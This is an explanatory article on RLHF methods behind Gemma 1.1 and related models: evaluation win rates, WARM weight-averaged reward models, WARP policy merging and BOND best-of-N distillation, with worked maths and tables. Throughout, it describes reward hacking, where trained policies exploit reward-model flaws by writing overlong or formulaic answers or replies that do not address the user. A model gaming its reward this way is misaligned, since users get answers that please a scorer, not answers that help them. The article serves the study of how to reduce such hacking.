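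| Model | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0 7B | 51.7% [49.6, 53.8] | 58.0% [55.9, 60.1] |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 61.2% [59.3, 63.0] | 63.5% [60.7, 66.1] |
| Gemma 1.0 2B | 41.6% [39.5, 43.7] | 56.5% [54.4, 58.6] |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 45.0% [43.1, 46.9] | 60.1% [57.3, 62.8] |

All four win rates rose. The 7B model's 9.5-point gain on instruction following is far too large to be due to chance. The model went from roughly level with Mistral 7B to clearly ahead, and its losses fell from 39.1% of comparisons to 29.8%. The 2B model gained less, and the confidence intervals for its two versions overlap slightly on both tests.

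These numbers show that Gemma 1.1 was better, but not how much of the improvement came from the algorithm. Google also fixed a bug in multi-turn conversations and stopped the model from starting every response with "Sure,". Raters who saw that opening hundreds of times might well have marked responses down for it, regardless of the rest. Neither the report nor the card says whether the SFT data, the human comparisons or the reward model stayed the same between versions.

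The raters also never compared Gemma 1.0 with Gemma 1.1 directly. The gain is the difference between two sets of results against Mistral, perhaps from different raters. The report contains no experiment that isolates the algorithm's effect. That would have required training the same SFT model twice, once with REINFORCE and once with the new method, with the same reward model and prompts and equally careful tuning.

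### The same algorithm in RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma

Two related model families used similar post-training. *RecurrentGemma* (2024), by Google DeepMind's Griffin, RLHF and Gemma teams, introduces models that compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The teams write that they follow Gemma's approach to instruction tuning, "including a novel RLHF algorithm", and cite the Gemma report. The first version of that report names REINFORCE, while the revised version also calls its algorithm "novel" without naming it.

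Google also compared RecurrentGemma's chat models with Mistral 7B, on about the same number of prompts. The 9B model won 59.3% of the instruction-following comparisons and the 2B model won 43.7%, both within two points of the Gemma 1.1 model of similar size. (Gemma 7B has nearly as many parameters as RecurrentGemma 9B once its embeddings are included.) The 9B model's win rate was well above that of Gemma 1.0 7B, even though Google had pre-trained it on a third as much text as Gemma 7B. This suggests that the newer post-training recipe works on a different architecture, though the recipe includes data as well as an algorithm.

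The CodeGemma Team's *CodeGemma* (2024) has the clearest statement that the algorithm changed. Google released these coding models on 9 April and updated two of them on 3 May. The team writes that version 1.1 of its 7B chat model differs from 1.0 in its reinforcement learning algorithm, "based on Gemma 1.1", and in how its synthetic data was generated. The "novel" algorithm was therefore different from the old REINFORCE variant. The CodeGemma Team thanks seven people for reinforcement learning, including all six listed under RLHF in *RecurrentGemma*, so CodeGemma and RecurrentGemma probably used the same method.

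The updated CodeGemma model scored higher on most tests. Its score rose from 56.1% to 60.4% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and from 41.2% to 47.3% on GSM8K. The new synthetic data could explain some or all of this. On versions of HumanEval in other languages, C# rose from 26.7% to 54.7%, while Rust rose by about one point and Kotlin fell by nearly four. A better general-purpose algorithm is unlikely to double the score in one language and leave others almost unchanged, so much of the C# gain probably came from the data or from a formatting fix.

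## Averaging reward models and policies (WARM and WARP)

The Gemma Team used a second judge to look for reward hacking during training. Another group at Google DeepMind tried to make reward models harder to exploit. A month before the first Gemma release, *WARM* (weight averaged reward models; Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) proposed training several reward models and averaging their parameters into one model. Five months later, *WARP* (weight averaged rewarded policies; Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to policies. Alexandre Ramé led both projects, and Google's later reports on Gemma cite them.

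### Why averaging parameters can work

To average two networks, a developer computes the mean of each pair of corresponding parameters. It is surprising that this ever produces a working model, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and two networks can store the same skill in different places.

A tiny network with one input, x, and two internal units shows the problem. Each unit multiplies x by a weight and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two units' results.

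| | Weights into the units | Weights out of the units | Output when x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 3 |
| Network B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B both return x for every input and differ only in which unit computes what, yet averaging their weights produces a network that always returns zero. A large network has an enormous number of equivalent arrangements, so two separately trained models will almost certainly end up with different ones.

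Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint mostly avoid this. Pre-training has already determined which part of the network does what, and fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little. Models along the straight line between two fine-tuned models in parameter space therefore usually perform well too. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity, a term that *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits to Frankle and colleagues.

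Ramé and colleagues define the property for two reward models with parameters φ₁ and φ₂. For every λ between 0 and 1,

accuracy of ((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ) × accuracy of φ₁ + λ × accuracy of φ₂

Accuracy here is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher reward. If two reward models are right 75% and 77% of the time, then under the inequality an equal mix of their parameters would be right at least 76% of the time. The inequality has been observed in experiments, but no theorem guarantees it for a new pair of models.

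Weight averaging fails when developers train both models from scratch, even if the two runs start from the same random weights. However, the runs don't have to share all of pre-training. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) describes earlier work in which two training runs of a vision network reached linearly connected solutions after sharing only the first epochs (passes through the data). Models with different architectures can't be averaged either, because their parameters don't match up one to one.

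Fine-tuning can also break the connection if the runs diverge too far, so Ramé and colleagues kept their training settings within a mild range. A reward model also needs a final layer that a language model lacks, which turns the network's internal features into a single score. Starting with a random final layer would have distorted those features early in training. The team therefore trained this layer first, with the rest of the network frozen, and gave every reward model the same copy to start from.

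### Two weaknesses of a reward model

WARM targets two causes of reward hacking. The first is distribution shift, in which the policy moves during training towards text that raters never compared. On such text, the reward model may rely on features that merely correlated with quality in its training data. Its scores can also become more extreme, which pushes the policy even further from that data.

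The second cause is inconsistent labels. Raters get tired, misunderstand the task or rely on superficial signs of quality such as length, bullet points and politeness. They also disagree about what makes a good answer. Ramé and colleagues note that the raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. A large enough reward model can memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones.

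An established remedy is to score each response with an ensemble of reward models and combine the scores, usually by taking the mean. This helps because the models make somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

### How much error an average removes

Suppose four reward models have errors with the same variance, σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their mean error adds up four variances and twelve covariances and divides by sixteen:

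(4σ² + 12 × 0.5σ²) / 16 = 0.625σ²

Averaging the four predictions therefore leaves 62.5% of the variance. In general, M models with pairwise correlation ρ leave a share of ρ + (1 − ρ)/M:

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 4 | 25% | 62.5% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 91% |

Adding models cannot bring the share below ρ. Four models with uncorrelated errors are far better than ten with nearly identical errors, so differences between the models matter more than their number. The formula also covers only the error that varies from model to model. If all four models overrate long answers by half a point on average, the ensemble does too.

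These figures apply to averaged predictions, but averaged parameters give nearly the same result when the models are close together. Let φ̄ be the average of the parameters and dᵢ the difference between model i and that average. If dᵢ is small, a model's reward is approximately

r(φ̄ + dᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + ∇r(φ̄) · dᵢ

The differences dᵢ sum to zero by definition, so averaging this expression over all the models removes the second term and leaves r(φ̄), the reward from the single averaged model. In the example, that model would also keep about 62.5% of the variance.

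The approximation ignores terms that grow with the square of the differences between the models, and these terms dominate when the models are far apart. The two-unit networks are an extreme case, since averaging their outputs gives the right answer but averaging their parameters produces a network whose output is useless. Developers who use WARM therefore need reward models that are different enough to make different mistakes but similar enough that averaging their parameters still works.

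### The WARM procedure

WARM has three steps:

1. **Shared start.** Every reward model starts from the supervised fine-tuned language model, with the same pre-trained final layer.
2. **Varied training.** The team trains M reward models on the same comparisons. Each run sees the data in a different order and has a slightly different learning rate and dropout, a setting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The runs also start from different checkpoints along a single SFT run.
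3. **Averaging.** The team averages the final parameters, φ_WARM = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M, and uses the result as the only reward model.

In the summarization experiments, the starting checkpoints were taken 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps into SFT. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging several checkpoints from a single reward-model run, which takes less compute, but it did less well. Early checkpoints were less accurate, and late ones were too similar to each other for averaging to help much.

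The cost advantage over an ensemble comes after the reward models have been trained:

| | Ensemble of M models | WARM with M models |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training runs | M | M |
| Reward models in memory during RLHF | M | 1 |
| Scores to compute for each response | M | 1 |

With six models and a batch of 128 responses, an ensemble computes 768 scores at every step of reinforcement learning, while WARM computes 128. This saves more compute with larger reward models, which are generally better. WARM doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the reward models, but developers often train several anyway to find good settings, and WARM uses the extra ones.

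Some ensembles need much less memory than M complete models, so WARM has a smaller advantage over them. The literature review in *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one large network and differ only in their final layer. In others, the members differ in their LoRA adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a shared network. One comparison found the LoRA version better at preventing reward hacking.

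### Memorising fewer mistakes

WARM approximates an ensemble at lower cost. Ramé and colleagues claim that an averaged model is also less likely than an ensemble to memorise mistaken labels.

To test the claim, the WARM paper swapped the labels of 25% of the training comparisons, so that the worse response was marked as preferred. It then trained pairs of reward models and compared averaging their parameters with averaging their predictions. In the pair plotted in most detail, both methods reproduced a little under half of the swapped labels, but the parameter-averaged model reproduced fewer. That model also did slightly worse on correctly labeled training examples. But it was as good or better on held-out comparisons, and better still on summaries from models that had not supplied any training data. Its lead on those summaries was real but small, less than a percentage point in that pair.

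The team explains the result with a simplified model of learning. Suppose that a share p of runs learn to use a certain feature of the text. To use the feature, a network needs an earlier layer that detects it and a final layer that gives it weight. In an ensemble, each run that learned the feature has both, so the feature counts in proportion to p. WARM averages the two layers separately, so the detector and the final weight each have strength p, and the feature counts in proportion to p².

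| Share of runs that learn the feature | Influence in an ensemble | Influence after weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

In an ensemble, a feature that nine runs in ten learn has nine times the influence of a feature that one run in ten learns. After weight averaging in a two-layer network, it has 81 (9²) times the influence, and with L layers it would have 9^L times. Rare features are often quirks that one run used to fit a few mistaken labels, so weakening them should reduce memorisation.

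The derivation assumes a two-layer classifier, features that don't overlap and an unlimited number of runs, so its exact numbers do not carry over to language models, but it matches the direction of the label-swapping results. It also shows a limit of averaging, which leaves a feature at full strength if all the runs learn it, whether that feature is accuracy or length.

### The summarization experiments

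Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on TL;DR, the Reddit summarization data that Google researchers had used for SLiC-HF and RSO. A large version of Google's PaLM model chose the better summary in each training comparison. The team trained ten reward models from PaLM-XXS, a much smaller version, and ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 comparisons of summaries from other PaLM models. "WARM with M = 6" averages the weights of the six most accurate reward models.

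Before any reinforcement learning, mixing reward models improved accuracy only modestly. For pairs trained on clean labels, all accuracies, mixed and individual, were between about 75.8% and 76.5%. The averaged models and the prediction ensembles performed almost identically, as the approximation predicts. Mixing gave a larger gain over the individual models when their training had differed more.

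Small differences in accuracy can have larger effects once a system searches for high rewards. This was first tested with best-of-N sampling. In one set of tests, a T5 policy wrote up to 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The large PaLM model, acting as judge, preferred WARM's choice to a random summary from the same policy up to 92.5% of the time. No other selection method won half of its comparisons against WARM with M = 6.

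The team then trained policies with a version of REINFORCE and a KL penalty, using PaLM-XS, a model larger than the reward models. These were the main results with clean labels:

| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| WARM policy (M = 6, 3,500 steps) against the SFT policy | 99.8% |
| The same WARM policy against a policy trained with the best single reward model (3,000 steps) | 79.4% |

The team also tracked reward hacking during training by scoring responses with a separate, larger reward model that no policy trained against. These scores rose at first for every policy, then collapsed. With WARM, they peaked higher and collapsed later. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the last four models were the least accurate. The best KL penalty was weaker for WARM than for a single reward model, because the policy could move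 further before the rewards became misleading.

The 79.4% figure is strong evidence only that WARM helped a policy satisfy the large PaLM model that judged it. The same model had labelled the reward models' training data, so it stood in for the person whose preferences the system was trying to learn. No human raters took part, although earlier research had found that this kind of AI judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. A win rate of 99.8% is hard to imagine with individual human raters, given how often those for InstructGPT disagreed.

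The comparison with ensembles is also incomplete. To save computation, the team tested ensembles of only two models. WARM did better than these with two models and better still with six, but the team did not test an ensemble of six. Such an ensemble might have matched WARM, though it would have required more computation.

### Errors that all the reward models share

A month before WARM, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research (2023) published a less optimistic account of ensembles. In *Helping or Herding?*, they found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, and that the best ones combine models with different pre-training.

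To study this, the team pre-trained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. For each of three tasks, the team then fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were TL;DR summaries, helpful dialogue, and summaries that stay faithful to a news article.

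The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their mean accuracy on TL;DR was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pre-training runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both TL;DR and dialogue. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, because the policy adapted to the particular model scoring it. Models from the same pre-training run agreed more often, including on responses that models from other runs rated much lower.

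Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models in two ways. The members of a "pretrain ensemble" came from different pre-training runs, while those of a "finetune ensemble" shared one pre-training run and differed only in fine-tuning. To make the members' scores comparable, they added a small penalty in training that kept each pair's rewards centred on zero. They combined the scores in several ways, including the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the reward when the members' scores differ. They evaluated the policies with a larger reward model and, separately, with PaLM 2.

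Both kinds of ensemble did better than single reward models, and pretrain ensembles did best. This is a drawback for WARM, which can only average models that share pre-training and so can only replace finetune ensembles. Separate pre-training lowers ρ in the variance formula. With invented correlations of 0.8 for a finetune ensemble and 0.5 for a pretrain ensemble, five models would leave 84% of the variance in the first case and 60% in the second.

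Pre-training is by far the most expensive part of building a large model, so a developer seems unlikely to do it five times for a pretrain ensemble just to get better reward models. A team with one pre-trained model loses little by accepting WARM's restriction, since it could not have afforded the better alternative.

Even pretrain ensembles did not reduce some kinds of reward hacking. Policies trained for factual summaries made them too short, while those trained for overall summary quality made them too long. Dialogue policies overused formulaic answer formats. In one case, every member of an ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the user. The members had learned the same mistake from the same human comparisons, so there was no disagreement the ensemble could use to correct it.

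WARM has this weakness as well. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on summary length, the averaged model will probably do the same. WARM also can't lower the reward when its component models disagree, as an ensemble can, because the averaged model gives one score that doesn't show how much they differed. This loss may be small, because *Helping or Herding?* found that simply averaging an ensemble's scores often did about as well as rules that take disagreement into account.

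Dealing with the shared errors would take better labels or a different training objective, and researchers are still working on both. Two 2026 papers on biased or fragile reward models, *Reward Bias Substitution* and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, cite WARM, which suggests interest in the method but doesn't test it.

### WARP's three averages

WARM averages reward models and does not address problems in the policy itself. As the policy drifts from the SFT model during RLHF, it can lose general knowledge and variety, but a KL penalty strong enough to prevent this also limits the reward. Ramé and colleagues therefore judged policies on both reward and KL divergence from the SFT model. The best achievable combinations form a Pareto front, a curve on which no policy can get more reward without a higher KL divergence. WARP uses three kinds of averaging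 to reach a better front.

**A moving anchor.** In WARP, the KL penalty ties the policy to a moving average of its own recent parameters instead of to the SFT model. After each step, the system updates this anchor:

θ_anchor ← (1 − μ) × θ_anchor + μ × θ_policy

The anchor starts as a copy of the SFT model. With μ = 0.01, the starting parameters make up 37% of it after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. From then on, the anchor follows the policy at a distance of about 100 steps. The penalty now limits how fast the policy moves, not how far it can eventually go. (The general set-up in *WARP* gives μ as 0.01, but the description of the anchor experiment gives 0.1, which would shorten the distance to about 10 steps.)

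**An average of separate policies.** WARP then trains M policies independently from the same start, each with its own moving anchor. In the main experiments, M was two and the runs differed only in the order of the prompts. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes that the two runs made to the starting parameters, θ_init. An ordinary average would add half of each change to θ_init. Ramé and colleagues use spherical interpolation instead, which for an equal mix gives

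θ_merged = θ_init + [sin(Ω/2) / sin Ω] × (δ₁ + δ₂)

where Ω is the angle between the two changes. The team measured angles close to 90 degrees, which means that the runs had changed the parameters in almost unrelated directions. At 90 degrees, the factor in brackets is about 0.71.

Suppose the model has only two parameters, and the changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has length 1.

| Method | Combined change | Length |
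|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 |
| Spherical interpolation | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.00 |

The ordinary average shrinks the change by 29%, which moves the model back towards its starting point. Spherical interpolation preserves the length of the change. In the experiments, it gave higher rewards than the ordinary average but also a slightly higher KL divergence. The team applied it separately to each of the model's 28 layers because the angle varies between layers.

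**A step back towards the start.** Finally, WARP mixes the merged policy with the model from which the round began:

θ = (1 − η) × θ_init + η × θ_merged

Setting η = 1 gives the merged policy, and η = 0 gives the starting model. Values in between are useful because, as η decreases, KL divergence shrinks faster than the reward gain. For small changes, the reward gain is roughly proportional to η, while KL divergence is roughly proportional to η² because it has its minimum, zero, at η = 0.

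| η | Share of the reward gain kept | Share of the KL divergence kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% |

A language model trained for thousands of steps will not follow this pattern exactly. But Ramé and colleagues found that stepping back lowered the KL divergence proportionally more than the reward, and that the mixed models had better combinations of reward and KL divergence than any checkpoint from the original training runs.

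### Repeating the rounds

Each round of WARP ends with a choice of η, usually 0.3. The resulting model keeps some of the reward with a small increase in KL divergence. The next round trains two new policies from this model, merges them and moves the result partway back toward it. Each round can therefore gain reward from a better starting model than the previous round had.

After the last round, the developer mixes the merged policy with the original SFT model, choosing the mixing weight η to suit the product. A higher η favours reward over the SFT model's general knowledge. Changing η requires no further training, so a team can try many values with little compute.

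WARP requires more reinforcement learning than an ordinary run. In the main experiment, the team trained two policies in each of five rounds, for 9,000 steps in the first round, 7,000 in the second and third, and 5,000 in the last two. The total was 46,000 steps by the end of the third round and 66,000 by the end of the fifth, compared with 9,000 for a single ordinary run. The two runs in a round can take place in parallel on separate machines, and the final policy needs no more computing power to use than any other model of its size. Ramé and colleagues call the extra training "a feature rather than a bug" because it lets developers use more computing power to improve a model after pre-training has ended.

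### WARP on Gemma 7B

The experiments trained Gemma 7B on conversation prompts using the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE. The first compared anchors for the KL penalty. Without a penalty, the reward rose very quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, which the team took as a sign of reward hacking. With the SFT model as a fixed anchor, the reward levelled off early at about −0.62 when β was 0.1, and at about −0.46 when β was 0.01. The moving anchor, with β at 0.1, gave the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence overall, although the fixed anchor with β at 0.01 matched it at low KL divergence.

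Merging then improved the front further. Merging more policies helped, up to the five the team tried. Each extra round of WARP improved the front again, with smaller gains after the first few rounds.

These curves all depend on the reward model used to train the policies. The WARM experiments used a larger, independent reward model as a check, but the WARP team had no larger one to check against because it trained with the largest available. A rising reward could partly reflect hacking, especially far from the SFT model. The team therefore also compared the policies' answers with those of three open models from Mistral AI, on prompts kept out of training. An answer scored 1.5 if it was much better than the Mistral model's, 1 if better, 0.5 if slightly better and 0 for a tie, with negative scores for worse answers.

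| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v0.1 | Against Mistral 7B v0.2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0 7B | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One REINFORCE run, moving anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

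Comparing the single REINFORCE run with the WARP rounds is the best test of merging, since all of them used the moving anchor. By round three, WARP had gained 0.08 to 0.11 points. Changing one comparison in five from a tie to "slightly better" would produce a gain of 0.1, so the improvement is useful but not dramatic. Rounds four and five added nothing. The scores have no confidence intervals. The table also has no single run trained for as many steps as three rounds of WARP, so some of the gain might have come from the longer training alone.

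It is also not entirely clear who judged the answers. For the comparison procedure, Ramé and colleagues cite a paper on using language models as judges, which suggests an automatic judge. The earlier human tests of Gemma 1.1 are therefore not directly comparable with these results, even though both put Gemma 1.1 ahead of Mistral 7B v0.2.

The single REINFORCE run nearly equalled Gemma 1.1, which Google had trained with the algorithm it described only as "novel". This weakly suggests that the unnamed algorithm had no great advantage over REINFORCE with a moving anchor, though the two models may have had different data and reward models.

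Ramé and colleagues also ran the round-three policy on standard benchmarks of coding, knowledge and reasoning:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma 1.1 7B | WARP, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Python programming | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval | Python programming | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| MMLU | Knowledge across many subjects | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 25.6 | 31.0 |
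| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 53.1 | 58.8 |

WARP scored higher on all six benchmarks. The gain of 11.2 points on GSM8K stands out, while scores for knowledge, which post-training does little to add, barely changed. The results fit the claim that WARP preserves abilities learned in pre-training, but they can't establish it because the table has no scores for the SFT model or the single REINFORCE run. Those scores would have shown how much ordinary RLHF takes away and how much merging restores.

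WARP can improve a policy only as far as its reward model is right, because merging keeps any habit that all the policies learned from that model, such as writing long answers. *WARP* has an appendix on a possible length bias and how to correct it. A team could train WARP policies with a WARM reward model, which would make some of the reward model's errors less harmful, but not those shared by all the models averaged into it.

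## Best-of-N distillation (BOND)

The "novel" reinforcement learning algorithm that Google used to train Gemma 1.1 was J-BOND. Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified it in July 2024, when they introduced best-of-N distillation (BOND) and J-BOND, its practical version. They write that Google used J-BOND to train both sizes of Gemma 1.1 and of RecurrentGemma, as well as CodeGemma 1.1. Google also named BOND in its later report on Gemma 3.

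BOND moves the extra computation of best-of-N sampling from inference to training. Sessa and colleagues first worked out how often best-of-N sampling returns each possible response, then trained a policy to match those probabilities.

### How best-of-N sampling changes the odds

The reward quantile q(y) of a response y is the probability that a random response from the reference model to the same prompt scores lower. A response that scores higher than 90% of the reference model's responses has a quantile of 0.9.

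Best-of-N sampling returns y if one of the N samples is y and the other N − 1 all score lower. A given sample is y with probability π_ref(y), the others all score lower with probability q(y)^(N−1), and y can appear in any of N positions. If no two responses tie, then

π_BoN(y) = N × π_ref(y) × q(y)^(N−1)

Best-of-N therefore multiplies each response's original probability by a weight of N × q^(N−1):

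| Reward quantile | Weight, N = 2 | Weight, N = 4 | Weight, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 2.92 | 3.29 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 3.88 | 13.8 |

With N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 2.92 times as likely, and a median response becomes half as likely. Only responses above about the 63rd percentile become more likely. For any N, no response can become more than N times as likely.

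This formula leaves out the chance of sampling the same response twice, which is tiny for long text but matters for short answers. Sessa and colleagues also derive the exact version, which is the probability that all N samples score no higher than y, minus the probability that they all score lower than y. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, best-of-four returns B only if all four samples are B, so it returns A with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

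### Why only the ranking matters

The reward affects these probabilities only through q, which depends only on how the responses rank by reward. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Raising the top reward from 3 to 30 would not change the best-of-N probabilities. Under the standard RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies probabilities by exp(reward / β), so the same change would push nearly all the probability onto the top response.

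The quantile is useful because Bradley–Terry scores are not comparable across prompts. It always runs from 0 to 1 and compares a response only with others to the same prompt. The drawback is that a narrow win counts the same as a huge one. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) notes that this is a poor fit for qualities with a meaningful absolute scale.

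Best-of-N sampling is also equivalent to a form of RLHF in which the reward is log q(y) and the KL penalty has strength 1 / (N − 1). The best policy for this objective multiplies each probability by exp((N − 1) × log q), which is q^(N−1), the same as best-of-N apart from a constant. A larger N therefore acts like a weaker penalty, with a strength of one-third for N = 4 and one-fifteenth for N = 16.

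Because of the logarithm, this reward increases more when a bad response improves than when a good one does. Moving a response from the 10th to the 20th percentile adds 0.69, while moving one from the 80th to the 90th adds only 0.12. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this emphasis on bad responses and the use of ranks make BOND harder to exploit than standard RLHF, but they did not test this separately.

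### The distance from the original policy

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is the average of log(π_BoN / π_ref) over the responses that best-of-N returns. Substituting the weight gives

KL = log N + (N − 1) × (average of log q)

For random responses from the reference model, q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For best-of-N responses, its density is N × q^(N−1), so the average of log q is

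∫₀¹ N × q^(N−1) × log q dq = −1/N

The divergence is therefore log N − (N − 1)/N, where log is the natural logarithm. For N = 4, this is 1.39 − 0.75, or 0.64 nats. For a given N, the divergence is the same for every prompt, language model and reward model, as long as ties and repeats are negligible.

The true divergence is smaller when responses repeat. In the two-response example it is 0.46, because A already has a probability of one half and so cannot become four times as likely. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives bounds for such cases.

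Best-of-N's win rate against a single response from the reference model is N / (N + 1), or 80% for N = 4, because each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest. Gui and colleagues proved that no policy with the same KL divergence from the reference model can improve this win rate by even one percentage point.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) makes a related comparison with standard RLHF. Under simplifying assumptions, best-of-N behaves like the best KL-constrained policy as responses get longer. But N must grow exponentially with response length, so the result is little guide to the small values of N that are practical. More importantly, all these results measure success by the reward model's ranking, which may differ from people's.

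### Estimating a response's rank

Sessa and colleagues estimate q by having the reference model write k responses to the prompt and calculating the share that score no higher than y, since a language model has too many possible responses to score them all and compute q exactly. They used 16 responses in their first experiments and found that even small samples worked well.

Small errors in estimating the quantile q matter more as N grows. If a response's true quantile is 0.9, an estimate from 16 samples has a standard error of 0.075, so estimates of 0.825 and 0.975 would both be unsurprising.

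| N | Weight if q looks like 0.825 | True weight (q = 0.9) | Weight if q looks like 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.92 | 3.71 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 3.29 | 10.9 |

The error hardly matters at N = 2, but at N = 16 it is the difference between making the response slightly less likely and making it eleven times as likely. Very poor responses cause a separate problem, because if every sample scores higher than y, the estimate is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

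Sessa and colleagues also tried training a second language model to predict q from the prompt and response. This model needed only one reference sample per prompt at each step, because it could generalize across prompts. With N = 8, the policy trained about as well as it did with the sampling method.

### Forward and backward KL divergence

BOND needs a measure of how far the policy π is from the best-of-N target. KL divergence gives two candidates, because its value depends on which of the two distributions the responses are sampled from.

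The forward divergence, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), averages over best-of-N responses. It is large if the policy rarely gives a response that best-of-N often gives, so reducing it makes the policy cover the full range of good responses. Developers can reduce it with supervised training on the best of N samples.

The backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), averages over the policy's own responses. It is large when the policy often gives responses that best-of-N rarely would, so reducing it makes the policy avoid bad responses, sometimes by settling on a few safe ones. Its gradient equals, up to a constant, a REINFORCE update with log q as the reward and a KL penalty of strength 1 / (N − 1).

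Suppose a prompt has two equally good kinds of answer and one bad kind, and the target gives them 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. Here are two imperfect policies:

| Policy | Good answer 1 | Good answer 2 | Bad answer | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The broad policy does better on forward KL even though nearly a third of its answers are bad, while the narrow policy does better on backward KL even though it almost never gives one kind of good answer. BOND penalizes both faults by using a weighted average of the two divergences, which Sessa and colleagues call the Jeffreys divergence. In most experiments they weighted the two equally.

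"BOND: Aligning LLMs with Best-of-N Distillation" tested an equal mix of forward and backward KL on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The policy was a supervised fine-tuned T5 model, and the reward came from another T5 model that judged whether a summary followed from its article. With N = 8, the mix reduced both divergences, while training on either one alone did worse on the other. The mix raised the summaries' reward quantiles about as much as backward KL alone and clearly more than forward KL alone. Results for N = 4 and N = 16 were similar. The paper gives all these results as curves, without final scores or a comparison by human readers.

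### Reaching a large N in small steps

A large N improves the target policy, but it needs more samples, makes errors in q more harmful and eventually encourages reward hacking. Sessa and colleagues repeat best-of-n with a small n, so they don't have to choose a large N at the start. The best of two responses, each of which was already the best of two, is the best of four. In general, M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to best-of-n^M from the original model.

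| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent N | KL from the start | Win rate over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.20 | 89% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

These figures assume that the policy matches its target perfectly in every round. In practice, the policy trains for a while toward the best-of-n version of an anchor model, which starts as a copy of the reference model. The current policy then becomes the new anchor, and training continues toward the new anchor's best-of-n version.

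On XSum, the team compared repeated small steps (n = 2 and n = 4), replacing the anchor every 1,000 steps, with single targets of N = 4, 8 and 16. Rewards levelled off with a single target, sooner for smaller N, but kept rising with repeated steps. At a given KL divergence, both approaches reached about the same quantiles, so repetition made it easier to raise rewards further but did not improve the trade-off between quantile and KL.

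### J-BOND

Writing text takes most of the time in this kind of training, so J-BOND uses very few samples. It always imitates best-of-2. For each prompt, one step works as follows:

1. The policy writes one response, y, and the anchor writes two.
2. The reward model scores all three.
3. For the forward part, the policy trains on the better of the anchor's two responses, as in supervised fine-tuning.
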